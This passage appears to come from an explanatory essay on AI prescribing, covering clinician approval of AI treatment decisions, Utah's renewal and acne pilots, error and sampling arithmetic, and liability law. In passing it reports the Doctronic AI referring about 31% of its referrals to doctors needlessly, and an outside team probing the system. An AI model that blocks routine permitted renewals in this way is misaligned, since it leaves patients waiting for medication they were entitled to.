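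A family doctor can approve a referral more safely than a reassurance that nothing is wrong, and a narrower restriction on chatbots could make the same distinction. A chatbot would not need a clinician's approval to tell the 68-year-old to have her foot examined today, but it would need approval to tell her that the wound can wait or that she should stay on 2,000 mg a day. This would lead to more unnecessary appointments, and ChatGPT Health was already sending about two-thirds of non-urgent cases to a doctor.

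## Whether a clinician must approve every treatment decision

Many doctors want a clinician to authorise every prescription, change of dose or treatment plan before it takes effect, however low the risk. The argument for such a rule has four premises:

1. Choosing a treatment requires judgement about the individual patient.
2. A clinician supplies that judgement better than a model does.
3. Approving each case applies the clinician's judgement to it.
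4. The benefit to patients exceeds the delay and the cost.

A universal rule is justified only if all four conditions hold for every kind of treatment decision. If one fails for a particular kind, such as renewing a cholesterol drug that someone has taken safely for years, there is a case for an exception.

### Whether every treatment needs individual judgement

Much prescribing is repetitive. In its proposal to let its AI renew prescriptions in Utah, the American health technology company Doctronic argues that clinicians often renew a long-term drug without any contact with the patient, or after a standard set of questions (proposal attached to Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, 2026). Software can ask the same questions without getting tired at the end of a clinic.

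The American College of Physicians (ACP) replies that renewals are often more complex than they look. A request for more tablets may give a doctor the chance to notice that a disease has got worse or that the drug is causing harm. For example, the 68-year-old's diagnosis and metformin dose could stay the same for years while her kidney function declined.

Both sides can be right, because most renewals may need no individual judgement while a few need a lot. In that case, the objection to the first premise holds only if the software can recognise those few and pass them to a doctor.

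### Whether the clinician judges better than the model

The second premise has become much harder to defend for diagnosis. Microsoft's MAI-DxO coordinates several language models that play a panel of clinicians. In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, King and Nori (2025) reported that it correctly diagnosed up to 85% of case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians. The physicians were at a disadvantage because they had no colleagues or reference works to consult, as PYMNTS's *Microsoft Pushes Toward ‘Medical Superintelligence’ in Healthcare* points out.

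Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a later study, published in *Science*, in which the physicians did have reference materials. MAI-DxO was right in 83% of very hard cases from the same journal, compared with 36% for the physicians. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

The AI and the physicians worked through these simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests, without having to examine a patient or persuade one to have a scan. The physicians were generalists, who in practice would refer many of the hardest cases to a specialist. Diagnosis is also only part of choosing a treatment. Two patients with diabetes and an eGFR of 38 may reasonably choose different treatments if one cares most about avoiding side effects and the other can't afford a newer drug. A model can ask about preferences too, so this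 isn't a permanent advantage for the doctor, but a model talking to a patient at home can't examine her, for example by feeling the pulse in her foot.

A defender of universal approval could also drop the second premise and argue only that the reviewing doctor doesn't need to be better than the model overall, as long as she catches some of its errors without adding more of her own. The doctors in the NOHARM trial thought of useful actions that GPT-5.4 had missed, even though many AI systems outscored them. This argument depends heavily on how review works, because a doctor who is worse than the model overall but can overrule it will sometimes do so wrongly.

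### Whether approval applies the clinician's judgement

A doctor can approve a plan without thinking much about it. In the trials with planted errors, doctors accepted many wrong answers. In the g-AMIE study, the reviewing doctors' edits worsened more diagnoses than they improved.

Even in ordinary practice, a clinician's approval may not involve careful review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes primary care clinics in which a covering clinician works through a queue of renewal requests, with limited review of each patient's recent tests. All of these approvals would satisfy a rule that required only a clinician's approval.

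Hospitals could improve poor reviews by showing doctors the source documents, limiting how many cases each doctor handles and training them to look for omissions. But a rule requiring clinician approval would then have to set a standard for the review, and even a good review can do more harm than good if the model is rarely wrong.

### A simple model of harm

Let *e* be the share of the model's plans that contain a serious error, *d* the share of those that review corrects, and *h* the share of sound plans that review spoils. The share of patients who end up with a seriously wrong plan is then:

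*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*h*

The first term counts the model's errors that the reviewer misses, and the second counts the errors the reviewer adds. Suppose reviewers correct 60% of serious errors and add errors to 2% of sound plans. The 60% is close to the results of the planted-error trials, but the 2% is a guess.

| Seriously wrong before review | Errors the reviewer misses | Errors the reviewer adds | Seriously wrong after review |
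|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 1.9% | 3.9% |
| 2% | 0.8% | 1.96% | 2.76% |

The same reviewer protects patients who use the worse model but harms those who use the better one. Review leaves the error rate unchanged when *e* equals *h*/(*h* + *d*), which is about 3.2% with these numbers. Review by these doctors would slightly raise the rate of potentially severe errors for the best system in NOHARM, from 2.9% to about 3.1%.

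Whether review helps depends heavily on *h*, the share of sound plans that doctors spoil. If a model is wrong 2% of the time, review helps only if doctors spoil fewer than about one sound plan in 80. Letting a reviewer stop a plan and send it to a second doctor, but not rewrite it alone, might lower *h*, because a mistaken objection would then cause a delay instead of a wrong treatment. The share of errors that doctors catch, *d*, may fall as errors become rarer, since doctors probably become less alert.

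The formula counts every serious error equally. If a reviewer prevents one fatal overdose but introduces two less severe errors that still count as serious, the total gets worse. Most people would still want her to review decisions. The formula also ignores the harm patients suffer while they wait.

Comparing error rates also leaves out consent and accountability. A patient may reasonably want a person to decide about her treatment even if a model makes errors at the same rate, or she may prefer a quick answer from the model. A doctor who approves a plan can explain it to her and answer for it afterwards, which has some value even when the doctor changes nothing.

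### Whether the benefit is worth the delay

Waiting for a doctor can be dangerous if the patient has to go without a drug in the meantime. The Utah office cites estimates that not taking medication as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and $100 billion to $300 billion in avoidable spending. It also says that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and that new patients may wait weeks or months for an appointment.

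These estimates cover every reason for missing medication, including forgetfulness and side effects, which faster renewal doesn't fix. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting a prescription. His examples include people who cannot afford the drug and people who have run out of refills, so automatic renewal could prevent less than that share.

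Approval doesn't have to take weeks. Doctronic sells video visits with a doctor for $39 and had more than 100 physicians in Utah when it applied. A doctor who receives a completed questionnaire might approve a renewal the same day. Utah law also lets a pharmacist dispense an emergency refill of many drugs without the prescriber's authorisation, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. The fourth premise is therefore weakest for people who have no doctor and can't easily reach one online, and for decisions so routine that a doctor would almost never change them.

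### How Utah's renewal pilot works

Utah is testing exceptions of this kind. In 2024 its legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily waive state rules so that companies can try out AI under supervision. Doctronic signed its agreement in October 2025 and launched the service in January 2026. The agreement lasts 12 months and allows one extension of up to 12 more.

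Patients create a free account, prove their identity and photograph an old prescription label or pill bottle. The AI reads the drug and dose from the picture. It then checks Surescripts, a network with records of dispensed prescriptions, and sends the case to a doctor if it finds a more recent prescription with a different dose. Otherwise it asks why the patient takes the drug and whether it works. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any laboratory tests the drug requires.

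If the answers fit its guidelines, the AI can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a new drug or change a dose. It must pass complex or contradictory cases to a doctor, and the patient can ask for a doctor at any time. Pharmacists can see that an AI issued the renewal and can also refer the case to a doctor. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician in person or by telehealth.

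*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, reports 192 eligible drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The list attached to the agreement includes statins, antidepressants, birth control pills, blood thinners and metformin. It excludes controlled substances and injections. The Utah office says it also excludes short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, which seems inconsistent with including metformin, since patients taking it need a yearly kidney test.

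Under the agreement, doctors' involvement decreases in three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a doctor licensed in Utah reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every renewal after the AI has issued it.
- After that, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Fierce Healthcare reports instead that the company would check only 10% of cases in the second phase. The agreement's version would find errors in time to warn most of the patients affected, whereas a 10% sample would miss most errors. The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) says that the AI must show "consistent safety" before the second phase begins.

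Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* reports that Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for its AI. The agreement also preserves patients' right to seek legal remedies. Yet the Utah office found that Doctronic's terms of service denied any liability for malpractice and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Malpractice insurance is of little use to patients who have waived the claims it covers. In May 2026 the office proposed removing the malpractice clause and not applying the cap to renewals. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the state's medical board, later listed clearer liability terms among the pilot's improvements.

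### From renewals to first prescriptions

Utah has since approved AI for decisions that involve more judgement, allowing a second company, Legion Health, to use it to renew prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs. The Utah Department of Commerce justifies the pilot by citing a shortage of mental health providers that leaves up to 500,000 residents without adequate care.

*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, October 2026) describes a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI issues first prescriptions for acne. The pilot is limited to adults without severe acne and to treatments applied to the skin. The AI uses photographs of the face and structured clinical data to choose from treatment plans approved in advance. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a doctor reviews them daily.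 In the last stage, a doctor reviews a sample each week.

Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in real cases. Whether a prescription is new is a poor measure of its risk. Choosing a first treatment is harder than renewing one, but a wrong cream will usually do less harm than a wrongly renewed blood thinner.

Two other pilots had not begun when ASCO AI in Oncology reported on them. One would authorise routine renewals, and the other would design exercise and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the three pilots approved that autumn could eventually provide medications and care plans without human review.

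### The first results

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of Doctronic's pilot. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor. The doctors agreed with 69% of these referrals and thought the other 31% were too cautious. These overcautious referrals made up about 8.7% of all requests, while a doctor questioned the AI's decision to renew in about 6.5%. The Utah office said it welcomed overcaution in a new system and was in no hurry to reduce it. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could adjust the system to approve more requests.

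A second doctor reviewed the cases in which the first had asked for more information. In 97% of the AI's recommended renewals, at least one of the two doctors found renewal appropriate. The second review could only raise this figure, because it didn't include renewals the first doctor had approved. For a fair comparison, the second doctor would also have to check a sample of those, and might find some of them doubtful.

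Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases, though the state has begun an independent evaluation. The physicians also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. Suppose the 68-year-old asks for more metformin and says she recently had a blood test, but doesn't mention the result. Surescripts would show the dose she has been collecting but not her eGFR of 38. If the AI recommended renewal, a doctor who saw only that record might well agree. The agreement rate would go up, even though neither had the eGFR result that should have made them stop.

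According to the state's slides, doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is a sensible standard for cases where careful doctors disagree, but it can't reveal mistakes that the AI and the doctors share.

The results provide little evidence about whether patients benefit. After about three months, the Utah office reported on its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had no robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measures of them for later phases. The agreement schedules measurement of the time from request to renewal for the third phase. Unless Doctronic also reports this time for the first phase, nobody will be able to tell how much delay a doctor's approval adds.

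### What a run of clean cases proves

By then, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the office. Doctronic had rated the risk from its disagreements with doctors as minor to moderate at most. An outside team that tried to trick the system found weaknesses, but the office judged them unlikely to harm typical users.

A record without serious errors is stronger evidence of safety when it covers more cases. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate. When *p* is small, this limit is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

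| Clean record | Patients | Serious errors could still be as common as |
|---|---|---|
| Nolla, first stage | 100 | 3% |
| Doctronic, first phase | 250 | 1.2% |
| Nolla, first two stages | 600 | 0.5% |
| Doctronic, first two phases | 1,250 | 0.24% |

The table counts one decision per patient. If Doctronic moved to its second phase after 250 clean cases and the true rate of serious errors was 1.2%, about 12 of the next 1,000 patients would get a seriously wrong renewal before a doctor looked at it. A company would need about 30,000 clean cases to show that the rate is below one in 10,000.

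The rule also assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only 60%, the limit rises from 3/*n* to 5/*n*, so a rate of 2% would still be possible after 250 cases with no errors found. The overall rate can also hide errors in one kind of case. With 250 patients and about 190 drugs, there is little more than one patient per drug, and most patients will be taking the common ones. A first phase with no errors found would therefore provide almost no evidence about a rarely used heart drug.

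Incident reports from the first phase are also limited because a wrong renewal can reach a patient in that phase only if the AI recommends it and a doctor approves it. The absence of reported incidents is therefore evidence about the AI and the doctors together. The doctors' disagreements with the AI are better evidence about the AI alone, provided that the doctors decide carefully.

Sampling in the third phase will be weaker at finding rare errors. If Doctronic renewed 1,000 prescriptions in a month, doctors would check 5% of them, or 50. Even if they found no errors in those 50, the error rate for that month could still be as high as 6%, and there would be a 95% chance that no doctor had checked a given patient's wrong renewal. Samples from several months can be combined only while the model and the kind of patient stay much the same.

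Fierce Healthcare reported that Utah's pilot was still in its first phase about seven months after it began. By then, the state had tested an AI that recommends prescription renewals to doctors, but it had no results on renewals issued without a doctor's approval.

### The objections to the pilot

In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. Eleven of its 14 members signed a letter asking for the pilot to be suspended immediately. They argued that a doctor who renews a prescription has to reassess the patient, adjust the dose if necessary and check that the drug still works.

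The state refused, saying the pilot was operating safely because a doctor was reviewing every renewal. This answered the objection only for the first phase. The board was mainly worried about the state's plan to let the AI issue renewals later without that review. The two sides have since set up a joint working group.

John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that any clinical decision without appropriate physician oversight puts patients at risk. This is too strong as a general claim, because review can add errors, and a patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets while waiting for it is also at risk.

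The Utah office accepts that a list of dispensed drugs lacks recent test results, new diagnoses and notes from hospital visits, and that this information matters most in chronic disease, which the pilot treats. It still decided not to require access to medical records. It proposed that Doctronic recommend record-sharing or a free telehealth visit, and ask patients who decline both to give a reason.

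The office argues that pharmacists, telehealth doctors and busy clinics already renew drugs with little information, so a strict rule would hold the AI to a higher standard than people. But it concedes that a pharmacist may know the patient and that an emergency doctor can examine her. A better argument for leniency is that people with no regular doctor may have no records to share, so requiring them could exclude the patients the pilot is most likely to help. However, a single blood test would settle the metformin question, and the state could require that test without requiring a full record.

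Other critics doubt that the pilots are lawful. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and that Nolla's AI may be a medical device that needs FDA review. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene in the renewal pilot.

Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, considers most of the drugs in Doctronic's pilot low-risk. She is more concerned about "scope creep", in which people accept AI for one limited purpose and soon find it doing much more. Utah went from renewals to first prescriptions in about nine months, and its slides mention some 40 new proposals. This would be less worrying if each new use required its own evidence, as the acne pilot does with its first 100 patients.

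### Matching approval to the risk

The Utah office responded to some of the clinical objections by treating drugs differently. In May it proposed these rules:

| Drug | What the office proposed |
|---|---|
| Flecainide, for irregular heartbeat | Remove it from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent clots | Ask about bleeding, new interacting drugs and planned procedures before each refill, and send any "yes" to a doctor. Limit the first refill to 30 days, require a doctor's visit at about day 90 and a review twice a year, and keep current laboratory results on file |
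| Short courses of steroids | Never renew them automatically |
| Long-term prednisone, a steroid | Require a doctor's visit at day 60 and every three months after that |
| Chlorthalidone, for high blood pressure | Require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a doctor's visit at day 90 |

The state's slides show that one drug has come off the list. Under rules like these, doctors spend their time where an error would do most harm. The harm model also supports this approach, since review is most useful where the AI is often wrong or its errors are severe.

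Risk depends on the patient as well as the drug. Metformin is safe for most people who take it, which may be why the office proposed no extra check. The 68-year-old, though, is at risk of a rare and often fatal complication. She may notice nothing as her kidneys get worse, and the AI doesn't have the test result that would reveal the problem. By these standards, the AI should need a recent blood test on file before it can renew metformin, as with chlorthalidone. A case with an eGFR below 45 would then go to a doctor, while a patient with healthy kidneys could get her tablets without waiting.

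A tiered scheme depends on assigning each case to the right tier. If the AI does this by interviewing the patient, a symptom it fails to ask about can put a dangerous case in the lowest tier, where no doctor will see it. Fixed criteria that a simple program can check, such as a drug's name, the patient's age or the date of a test, are cruder but easier to audit. Reviewers should also check a sample of cases from the lowest tier, because sorting errors will accumulate in it.

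The American Medical Association's standing policy already uses tiers, under which scrutiny should increase and a physician should step in earlier in a patient's care as the potential harm rises. *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026), a resolution put to the association's section for doctors in private practice, reprints the policy. "With few exceptions", a qualified human should be able to intervene in medical decisions or override the AI. The policy defines a qualified human as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI. This definition would exclude a pharmacist, and perhaps a family doctor who reviews a model's reading of a brain scan.

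Tyroch's resolution asked the association to draft model laws against substituting AI for a physician in prescribing or managing care. It responded to Utah's pilot and to proposals elsewhere, including a bill in Congress that would explore letting FDA-approved AI prescribe drugs.

The policies the AMA adopted in June 2026 are stricter than its standing policy because they rule out autonomous decisions by AI, whatever the risk. Doctronic's first phase could satisfy them, but its second and third could not, since the AI would issue renewals before any doctor had seen them. The AMA also does not explain in the June policies why a low-risk renewal needs the same protection as a new cancer drug.

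Under the association's October 2026 framework for AI agents, by contrast, AI must earn clinical authority through evidence. The two positions are compatible if the June policies describe what AI may do now and the framework describes how that could change. Otherwise they conflict, because the framework would let AI earn an authority that the June policies permanently rule out.

How strict such a framework is depends on the evidence it requires. A regulator could set a maximum rate of serious errors for each tier and use the 3/*n* rule to work out how many cases to check. For a limit of one in 1,000, that means about 3,000 cases with no serious errors, assessed by doctors who have the full record and don't work for the company. The regulator could also randomly assign some patients to approval before the renewal and others to review afterwards, and compare errors, missed doses and waiting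 times. Utah's phases come one after another, so any difference between them could be due to a new version of the model or a different mix of patients.

Authority earned this way would also have to lapse when the system changes. The AMA's June policies call for new audits of the AI that insurers use to review care whenever the model, its training data or the clinical guidelines change significantly. The same rule would make sense for an AI that prescribes, because 3,000 cases handled without error by last year's model are weak evidence of how its replacement will perform.

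## Who answers when the advice does harm

An AI that has handled 3,000 cases without a serious error can still harm the next patient. When it does, people usually ask who is responsible, but that combines several questions that can have different answers:

- Who caused the error?
- Who had the power to prevent it?
- Who must explain it to the patient?
- Who must pay?

A model misread the patient's kidney result of 28 as 58. The developer could have prevented the error by making the software ask her to confirm the number, and the hospital could have prevented it by showing the doctor her photograph of the result. She will probably ask the doctor for an explanation, because the doctor is the only one she has met. The doctor's insurer, the hospital or the developer might compensate her, or she might get nothing.

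English law already separates the duty to explain harm from liability to pay compensation for it. Health care organisations in England must tell patients about incidents that cause serious harm and must apologise, but an apology is not an admission of liability.

### Negligence, hospitals' duties and product liability

A patient who sues a doctor for negligence must prove that the doctor owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonably competent doctor, and harmed her as a result. A bad outcome doesn't prove negligence, and neither does a mistake that competent doctors would also have made. It can also be difficult to prove that the doctor's mistake caused the harm. Lactic acidosis in people who take metformin often has another trigger, such as a severe infection, so the patient would have to show that stopping the drug would probably have prevented it.

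A hospital usually has to pay for its employees' negligence even if its managers did nothing wrong. In many places it also has duties of its own, such as hiring competent staff, maintaining equipment and organising work safely. A hospital that gave one doctor 200 AI-written drafts an hour to approve could breach those duties even if the doctor did as well as anyone could at that speed. Many American doctors are independent contractors, which can make it harder to hold a hospital liable for their mistakes, but the hospital can still be liable for breaching its own duties.

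Product liability concerns the product rather than anyone's professional conduct. In the US it is mostly state law, and a patient who claims that a product's design was defective often has to show that a safer design was feasible. Adding a confirmation question, such as "I read this as 58, is that right?", would be a simple example of a safer design. But American courts have often declined to treat software and information as products.

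Under another American rule, the "learned intermediary" doctrine, the maker of a drug or medical device generally has to warn the doctor, but not the patient, about its risks. If courts extend the doctrine to medical AI, adding a reviewing doctor could protect the developer from some claims even where the doctor rarely catches an error.

### The EU's new product liability law

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud. It excludes free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. The directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, while those already on the market stay under the 1985 directive. An injured patient must prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless.

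Several other provisions matter for medical advice:

- A developer is liable for defects that its own updates introduce, and for failing to supply updates needed for safety.
- If a start-up builds a dose checker on another company's model and the model is the defective part, the patient can claim against both companies.
- A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if it refuses.
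- The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Once the AI Act's oversight duties apply to medical devices, this could catch a developer that gave doctors no practical way to check the model's reading.
- A doctor's mistake doesn't reduce what the developer owes the patient, and no contract can exclude the developer's liability to her.

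It is less clear what counts as a defect in a language model. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and nobody can reasonably expect a model, or a doctor, never to misread a number. A toaster with a loose wire differs from the others the factory made, but the same language model can read a thousand photographs correctly and misread the next. The patient would have a better argument if she showed that the model misreads printouts unusually often, or that the software hid the number from her.

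Developers might also argue that bad advice is only information, which the directive does not treat as a product. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view under the old law in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A chatbot differs from a newspaper because the software itself produces the advice. The directive covers software, so the argument may well fail, but no court has ruled on it under the new directive.

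The directive doesn't cover the doctor's own negligence. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposed law that would have made negligence claims involving AI easier to prove, so claims against doctors and hospitals still depend on each country's rules.

### One injury in three versions

Suppose the 68-year-old's eGFR really is 28, she keeps taking 2,000 mg of metformin a day, and she develops lactic acidosis that stopping the drug would have prevented. The answers to the four questions depend on why she kept taking it.

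| | A doctor approved wrong advice | A doctor rejected correct advice | No doctor saw the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who caused the error | The model misread the result, and the doctor missed it | The doctor | The model |
| Who could have prevented it | The developer, the hospital, and the doctor if she had the photograph | The doctor, and perhaps the hospital | The developer, and to some extent the patient |
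| Who must explain it | The doctor and the hospital | The doctor and the hospital | Nobody with a clear duty to this patient |
| Who may have to pay | The doctor or hospital for negligence, the developer for a defect | The doctor or hospital | The developer, if anyone |

If the doctor approved the advice, her liability depends largely on what her screen showed. If it showed the photograph beside the extracted value, a competent doctor would be expected to compare the two, and failing to do so looks negligent. If it showed only the model's note, even a diabetes specialist would have missed the error. The patient could still argue that no doctor should approve a dose without seeing the result it is based on. If that argument fails, the patient has better claims against the hospital that chose the screen and the developer whose model misread the number.

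In the second version, the model reads 28 correctly and advises stopping the drug. The doctor assumes the photograph is blurred and tells the patient to keep taking the drug. She would struggle to defend this even without the AI, because the drug label rules out metformin at that level and she could have repeated the test. The model's advice makes her position worse because it leaves a record that she was warned. The hospital might share the blame if its software raised so many false alarms that doctors had got used to dismissing them.

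When the patient gets the advice from a chatbot at home, malpractice law is of little use to her, since no clinician took her on as a patient. The developer will probably reply that, under its terms, the product is not for diagnosis or treatment, and that she could have compared the chatbot's 58 with her own printout. A court may reduce her compensation if it finds she was careless. In the EU, however, judges must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product, and a company that invites users to upload lab results can expect questions about what the results mean for their medicines. Under the directive, a cap on claims like the one in Doctronic's terms of service would not bind an injured patient.

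### What courts have decided so far

The best-known American ruling on a medical algorithm concerned a screening tool for heart abnormalities, not a language model. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, describes the wrongful death case, which reached Alabama's Supreme Court in 2023. The developer escaped liability because its licence agreement left the final medical decisions to doctors.

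If other courts follow that reasoning, a developer could shift much of its legal risk with one sentence in a contract, even if the doctor had no way of detecting the software's mistake. But Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies bear responsibility for what their AI systems do. A federal judge in Florida moved in that direction in May 2025, when she allowed a mother to pursue product liability claims against Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, over her son's suicide. The two sides agreed to settle in January 2026, so the claims never reached a jury.

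Public authorities can act even when nobody has been hurt. In 2024 the attorney general of Texas reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies, which used generative AI to summarise patients' charts for hospitals. He alleged that the company had advertised a misleadingly low hallucination rate. Pieces denied wrongdoing, and the settlement required it to be more open about its products' accuracy and limits.

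None of these cases decided who answers for a language model's advice on someone's diagnosis or treatment. News coverage of the doctors' campaign for legal protection mentions no such judgment and no disciplinary ruling against a doctor who relied on a language model. Some cases may have gone unnoticed, because most malpractice claims settle and many trial courts don't publish their decisions.

### How lay people assign blame

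In the US, a jury often decides whether a doctor was negligent, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented cases.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) gave 2,000 American adults a story about a doctor who received a treatment recommendation from an AI system. The AI recommended either standard or unusual care, the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient always came to harm. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more leniently for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended unusual care, they showed no similar leniency towards a doctor who rejected the advice and gave standard care.

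In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors in a fictional lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer on a scan. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI and what the AI had found.

| What the participants read | Thought the radiologist failed in their duty: brain bleed | Lung cancer |
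|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI missed the problem too | 50% | 64% |
| The AI found the problem | 73% | 79% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Participants judged the radiologist considerably more harshly when the AI had disagreed, but were not significantly more lenient, statistically, when it had agreed. Telling them the AI's error rates softened their judgement in some versions.

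On this evidence, the doctor who rejects the correct advice to stop metformin is in the worst position, because she has gone against both the AI and standard care. The doctor who approves the misread result shouldn't expect much sympathy just because the AI made the mistake first.

Jurors also see a biased sample of decisions. If a doctor correctly dismisses a false alarm and spares the patient a biopsy, nobody sues, so only the harmful dismissals reach court. This adds to the pressure on doctors to accept alerts they believe are wrong.

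These studies are limited because participants read short summaries alone, without hearing expert witnesses or arguing with other jurors, and neither study tested a chatbot that talks to patients. But lawyers consider likely verdicts when they settle, so public attitudes can affect cases that never reach a jury.

### Whether naming an overseer moves the blame

When a hospital names a doctor as overseer, patients have someone to ask, but the doctor also becomes the person others can blame if the advice does harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, whereas the human operator protects the technology and the company behind it by taking the blame.

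The objection is that blame should fall on whoever had control. A reviewing doctor did not train the model, choose it, design the screen or decide how many drafts she would receive. *The BMJ*'s argument against treating clinicians as a failsafe rests partly on this point. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former president of the AMA, told TechNation that the responsible party will often be the developer, the vendor, or whoever installed or bought the system, and that placing all the liability on the end user "seems misguided". Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* describes a brief in *JAMA Health Forum* that calls the doctor's position "no-win", because people expect her to rely on tools whose workings she can't see and still hold her fully accountable for the result.

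If doctors carry the risk for errors they can't detect, developers and hospitals have less reason to prevent them. A developer that had to pay for every misread eGFR would probably soon ask users to confirm the number.

The usual reply is that patients need one identifiable professional who is responsible for their care. Someone injured by a model's advice may face a start-up, the company whose model it uses, a hospital and an insurer, and each can blame another. A doctor is licensed and owes the patient a duty that doesn't depend on a software contract. A speaker on a panel reported by Medical Economics said that physicians who use AI should understand that they are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes". The speaker also wanted the law to make developers disclose what their tools can and can't do, so even this view doesn't put all the responsibility on the doctor.

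The reply is convincing about who should explain, but much less so about who should pay, and the two can be separated. A patient injured by a doctor in an English NHS hospital normally claims against the hospital trust, and a national scheme pays the compensation. The patient deals with one defendant, and the doctor still has to account for their decisions to the patient and the professional regulator. A similar arrangement for AI would let the 68-year-old claim from the hospital, which could then recover the money from the developer if the fault lay in the model. It wouldn't help someone who used a chatbot at home, because no hospital would be involved.

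The doctor should still bear some consequences for careless review, or she would have little reason to open the photograph. It seems fair to judge her by whether she used the checks available to her, and the hospital by whether those checks were adequate.

### The AMA's liability framework

On 29 October 2026, the AMA published its own framework, which gives separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and the health care organisations that deploy the tools. It builds on the AMA's recent guidance on how organisations should govern clinical AI (Muoio, 2026, *Who’s responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). The AMA's reason is that nobody should rely on doctors to protect patients from these tools when other people make so many of the decisions about building and deploying them (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

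*AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, which are promises to cover another party's losses. If a clinic agrees to indemnify its software vendor and an injured patient wins a case against the vendor, the clinic would have to pay. An opinion piece on KevinMD (2026), a site for commentary by health professionals, warns AI companies that careful clinicians will eventually read such terms and stop trusting the product. It says that disclaiming all responsibility worked for software that scheduled appointments, but doesn't work for software that writes a suicide risk assessment.

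Two weeks later, the AMA went further and called for new state and federal laws. Bettelheim reports its main requests:

- protection from liability for physicians when an AI product injures a patient although the physician used it as intended;
- a duty on AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and to disclose their products' limits and performance data;
- liability for hospitals, insurers and technology vendors that require the use of a particular product, if that use leads to a harmful error.

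The last request ties liability closely to control, since a doctor who must use a tool can't avoid its faults by choosing another. One of the AMA's examples is a plausible recommendation based on incomplete lab results or an outdated diagnosis, when the doctor may be unable to check the information behind it. The misread eGFR is the same sort of problem if the doctor sees only the note.

The protection for doctors is harder to assess because it depends on the words "as intended". American decision-support software can avoid device regulation only if its maker intends the doctor to be able to review the basis for each recommendation. A vendor could therefore write instructions telling doctors to verify every output. Any doctor who missed an error would then arguably have failed to use the product as intended and lost her protection. A broader version would be too generous, because it would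 protect a doctor who approved drafts without reading them.

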